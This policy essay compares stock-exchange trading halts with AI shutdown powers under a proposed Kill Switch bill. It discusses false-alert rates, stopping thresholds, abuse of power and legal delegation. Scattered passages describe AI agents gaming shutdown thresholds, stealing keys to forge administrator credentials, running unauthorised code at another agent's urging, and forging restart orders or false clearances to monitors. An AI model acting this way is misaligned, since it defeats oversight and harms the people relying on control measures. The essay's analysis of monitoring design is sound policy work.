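Stock exchanges have decades of experience with automatic stops. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell 22.6%. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady recommended trading halts to give traders time to reassess prices, check whether their trading partners could still pay, and find buyers. The exchanges adopted market-wide halts the following year.

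The current thresholds depend on how far the S&P 500, a broader index, has fallen since the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, with the same exception |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The first halt, on 27 October 1997, exposed a design mistake. The thresholds were fixed numbers of points, and share prices had risen so much that a 350-point fall was only about 4.5%. Trading stopped for half an hour. About 25 minutes after it resumed, prices fell to the next threshold, which closed the market early. The exchanges switched to percentages in 1998. Fixed thresholds for AI, such as the Kill Switch bill's $100 million in training costs, could become outdated in the same way, although the bill provides for annual updates.

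In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, 7% falls in the index triggered trading halts on four days. The index never fell as far as the 13% threshold, but it closed more than 7% down on three of those days. A working group of exchanges and other financial firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But its members had helped design and run the system, and nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without it.

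A badly chosen threshold can make matters worse. In January 2016, China began halting stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closing the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, investors rushed to sell before the second threshold was reached, and the market closed after less than half an hour. The authorities suspended the system that evening, three days after it was first used. An AI system that had information about its shutdown thresholds might similarly hurry to finish before a stop, or keep its behaviour just below them.

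Much shorter pauses can also help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in one important futures contract for five seconds. Selling slowed, buyers returned, and the contract's price began to recover, according to the official investigation. But many individual shares kept falling, and a few briefly traded for a cent. In response, regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 of these pauses affected 471 shares and funds, making it harder to work out what the funds were worth. A faulty update to an AI monitor could likewise stop thousands of unrelated runs at once.

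A market-wide trading halt is a much weaker analogy for a national AI shutdown than pausing one share is for pausing one AI run. An exchange can stop accepting trades because it owns the system they pass through, but no government or company has that kind of control over every AI system in a country. The trigger for a market halt is also easier to check, since prices are public and anyone can see whether an index has fallen 7%. Judging whether an agent is deceiving its overseers requires interpretation, and the evidence is usually on the developer's servers.

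Trading halts and AI shutdowns also end differently. A market can reopen after 15 minutes because the pause itself gives buyers and sellers time to adjust. Waiting doesn't fix a misbehaving AI agent, so someone has to find out what went wrong before restarting it, and a pause meant to be brief becomes expensive if that takes three days.

### Why most alerts would be false

Loss-of-control events are probably so rare that even a very accurate monitor would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a developer monitors 10,000 runs a day and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless run in 10,000. A real event happens once every 1,000 days, and the monitor always catches it. These figures are invented. Over 1,000 days, the developer would receive:

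- false alerts: 10,000 × 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000
- real alerts: 1

One alert in 1,001, or about 0.1%, would be real. If the monitor wrongly flagged one run in a million, there would be ten false alerts for each real one, and about 9% of alerts would be real. A monitor that missed half of all real events would roughly halve these percentages.

Further checks can raise confidence quickly. Suppose a second check confirms 90% of real alerts and wrongly confirms 1% of false ones. Ten of the original 1,000 false alerts would remain, and the chance that a confirmed alert was real would be about 8%. A third check of the same quality would raise that chance to about 89%. But this works only if the checks make different mistakes. Two AI reviewers that read the same misleading log could easily both be wrong.

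### When a stop is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that an alert is real, C the cost of a needless stop, and L the loss that a timely stop prevents. Stopping is better than doing nothing when the expected loss prevented exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm:

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which gives p > C / (C + L)

The earlier rule, p > C/H, is the same test written in terms of H, the harm prevented, instead of L, which is that harm minus the cost of the shutdown (L = H − C).

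The table applies the rule to three actions, again with invented figures.

| Action | Needless cost, C | Loss prevented, L | Stop if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one test run for half an hour | $1,000 | $10 million | 0.01% |
| Suspend a popular model for a day | $100 million | $2 billion | 4.8% |
| Shut down AI services nationwide | $10 billion | $20 billion | 33% |

An alert with a 0.1% chance of being real would justify pausing the test run, even though the pause would almost certainly be unnecessary. Over 1,000 days, pausing for false alarms would cost $1 million, and pausing for the one real alert would save $10 million. The same alert would fall far short of justifying a national shutdown.

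A developer might still be reluctant to pause the run, because much of the harm could fall on other people. If the company expected to bear only a tenth of the $10 million loss, its own threshold for pausing would rise to about 0.1%, and it would gain nothing on average from pausing. This is a good argument for making automatic pauses compulsory, because the company pays for every false alarm while most of the benefit goes to others.

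Someone who thinks a runaway system could kill everyone would put L far higher and could justify a national shutdown on very weak evidence. If officials applied that reasoning to every alert in the example, they would shut down the country's AI services about once a day. But the formula compares stopping only with doing nothing. Officials could also pause the suspicious run and spend ten minutes on further checks, while keeping the national shutdown as an option. That is usually better, unless the system is about to escape or already has.

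A brief pause suits automation because it affects one run, which engineers can normally resume from a saved state. But stopping an agent halfway through changing a hospital's records could leave the records unusable, so developers would need to plan a safe stopping point. A national shutdown would interrupt many such tasks at once, and restarting the models would not undo missed treatments or failed payments. It would also require many companies to act on evidence that no single monitor could collect. Software could prepare the options and alert the responsible officials, but people should probably decide whether to order a national shutdown.

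### Abuse of power

A president who can switch off AI models could use that power against companies he dislikes. This is a realistic concern in the United States, where a judge found in 2026 that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. In an August letter, senators said that the June order raised serious concerns about process and transparency, and that unpredictable decisions gave customers a reason to switch to Chinese open-weight models (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

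Without a new law, the government would still have its existing powers. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's argument that the government already has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent standard for using it. If a law stated the triggers for using that power, a court could compare the evidence with them. The Kill Switch bill would also require the Secretary to report every order, and the reasons for it, to Congress.

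The bill's triggers are still broad enough for officials to abuse. Concealing any "capability, intention, or action" from a monitor would qualify, however trivial the matter. An official looking for a reason to act could probably find an example in a widely used model. Making orders expire quickly would limit the damage.

### Attackers who use the switch

An attacker could try to trigger a shutdown, perhaps by planting text that makes a harmless agent look dangerous. A hostile government might do this to disable an opponent's AI defences just before a cyberattack. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a compulsory switch would cause disaster.

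The July intrusion gives some reason to take forged commands seriously. OpenAI's agents stole a key from an internal server and used it to create administrator credentials that the server accepted. Another agent had doubts about running unauthorised code at Hugging Face but went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Agents could also forge an instruction to restart or tell a monitor that staff had cleared an alert.

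Developers can reduce this danger by keeping the stop controls, and the keys that authorise a restart, on systems that agents cannot reach. They can also limit how much each automatic stop shuts down. An attacker who fools a monitor into pausing one test run gains little, but a command that stops all of a company's models should need approval from at least two people. Repeated false triggers might still lead staff to make the monitor less sensitive, so it would be safer to investigate a sudden rise in false alarms as a possible attack.

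### Dependence on the developer

All three forms of advance authority depend partly on the developer's honesty. A company could set its thresholds too high, switch off a monitor that kept interrupting valuable work, or withhold evidence an official needs. Casar wrote in September that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests. He also complained that the outside investigators of the July incident had only six days of supervised access. The Office of Senator Blumenthal raised similar reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing. These complaints show that members of Congress could not check OpenAI's account for themselves. They do not establish that OpenAI hid anything important, and its technical report disclosed many embarrassing details.

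The Kill Switch bill would require the government to verify that a company had carried out a shutdown order, for example through system records or an on-site inspection. Because this check would come only after an order, inspectors could also run unannounced drills to test the safeguards beforehand. Developers could send a regulator a continuous signal that their monitors were running, and a separate notice whenever an automatic stop was triggered or someone overrode it. The continuous signal would reveal almost nothing about the models, but officials would have reason to contact the developer if it suddenly stopped.

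Independent evaluators working inside the company could check whether the signal was truthful. Giella reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company will give independent evaluators "employee-like access". To help in an emergency, the evaluators would need permission to contact the government without first asking OpenAI.

### Legal limits on delegation

The US Congress can give officials broad discretion if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The Supreme Court has used that test since 1928 and applied it again in 2025, when it upheld a federal telecommunications fund. A power to stop AI systems under listed conditions would probably pass the test. Courts have been more sceptical when agencies claim sweeping new powers under old laws, which is another reason to prefer a specific statute to improvised export controls.

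Letting software issue a government order would be harder. Under the Kill Switch bill, the Secretary could take an alert into account but could not legally let monitoring software make the decision. Congress could change that, but a company would then have good grounds to challenge an order that no official had considered.

Stock exchanges avoid most of this difficulty because trading halts are part of their own rules, which the Securities and Exchange Commission approved beforehand. No official has to issue an order when prices fall. Congress could similarly require AI developers to adopt rules for pausing their own runs, and a regulator would approve the thresholds and inspect the results. The developer's software would then stop the system, and officials would need emergency powers only if that failed or the system had spread elsewhere.
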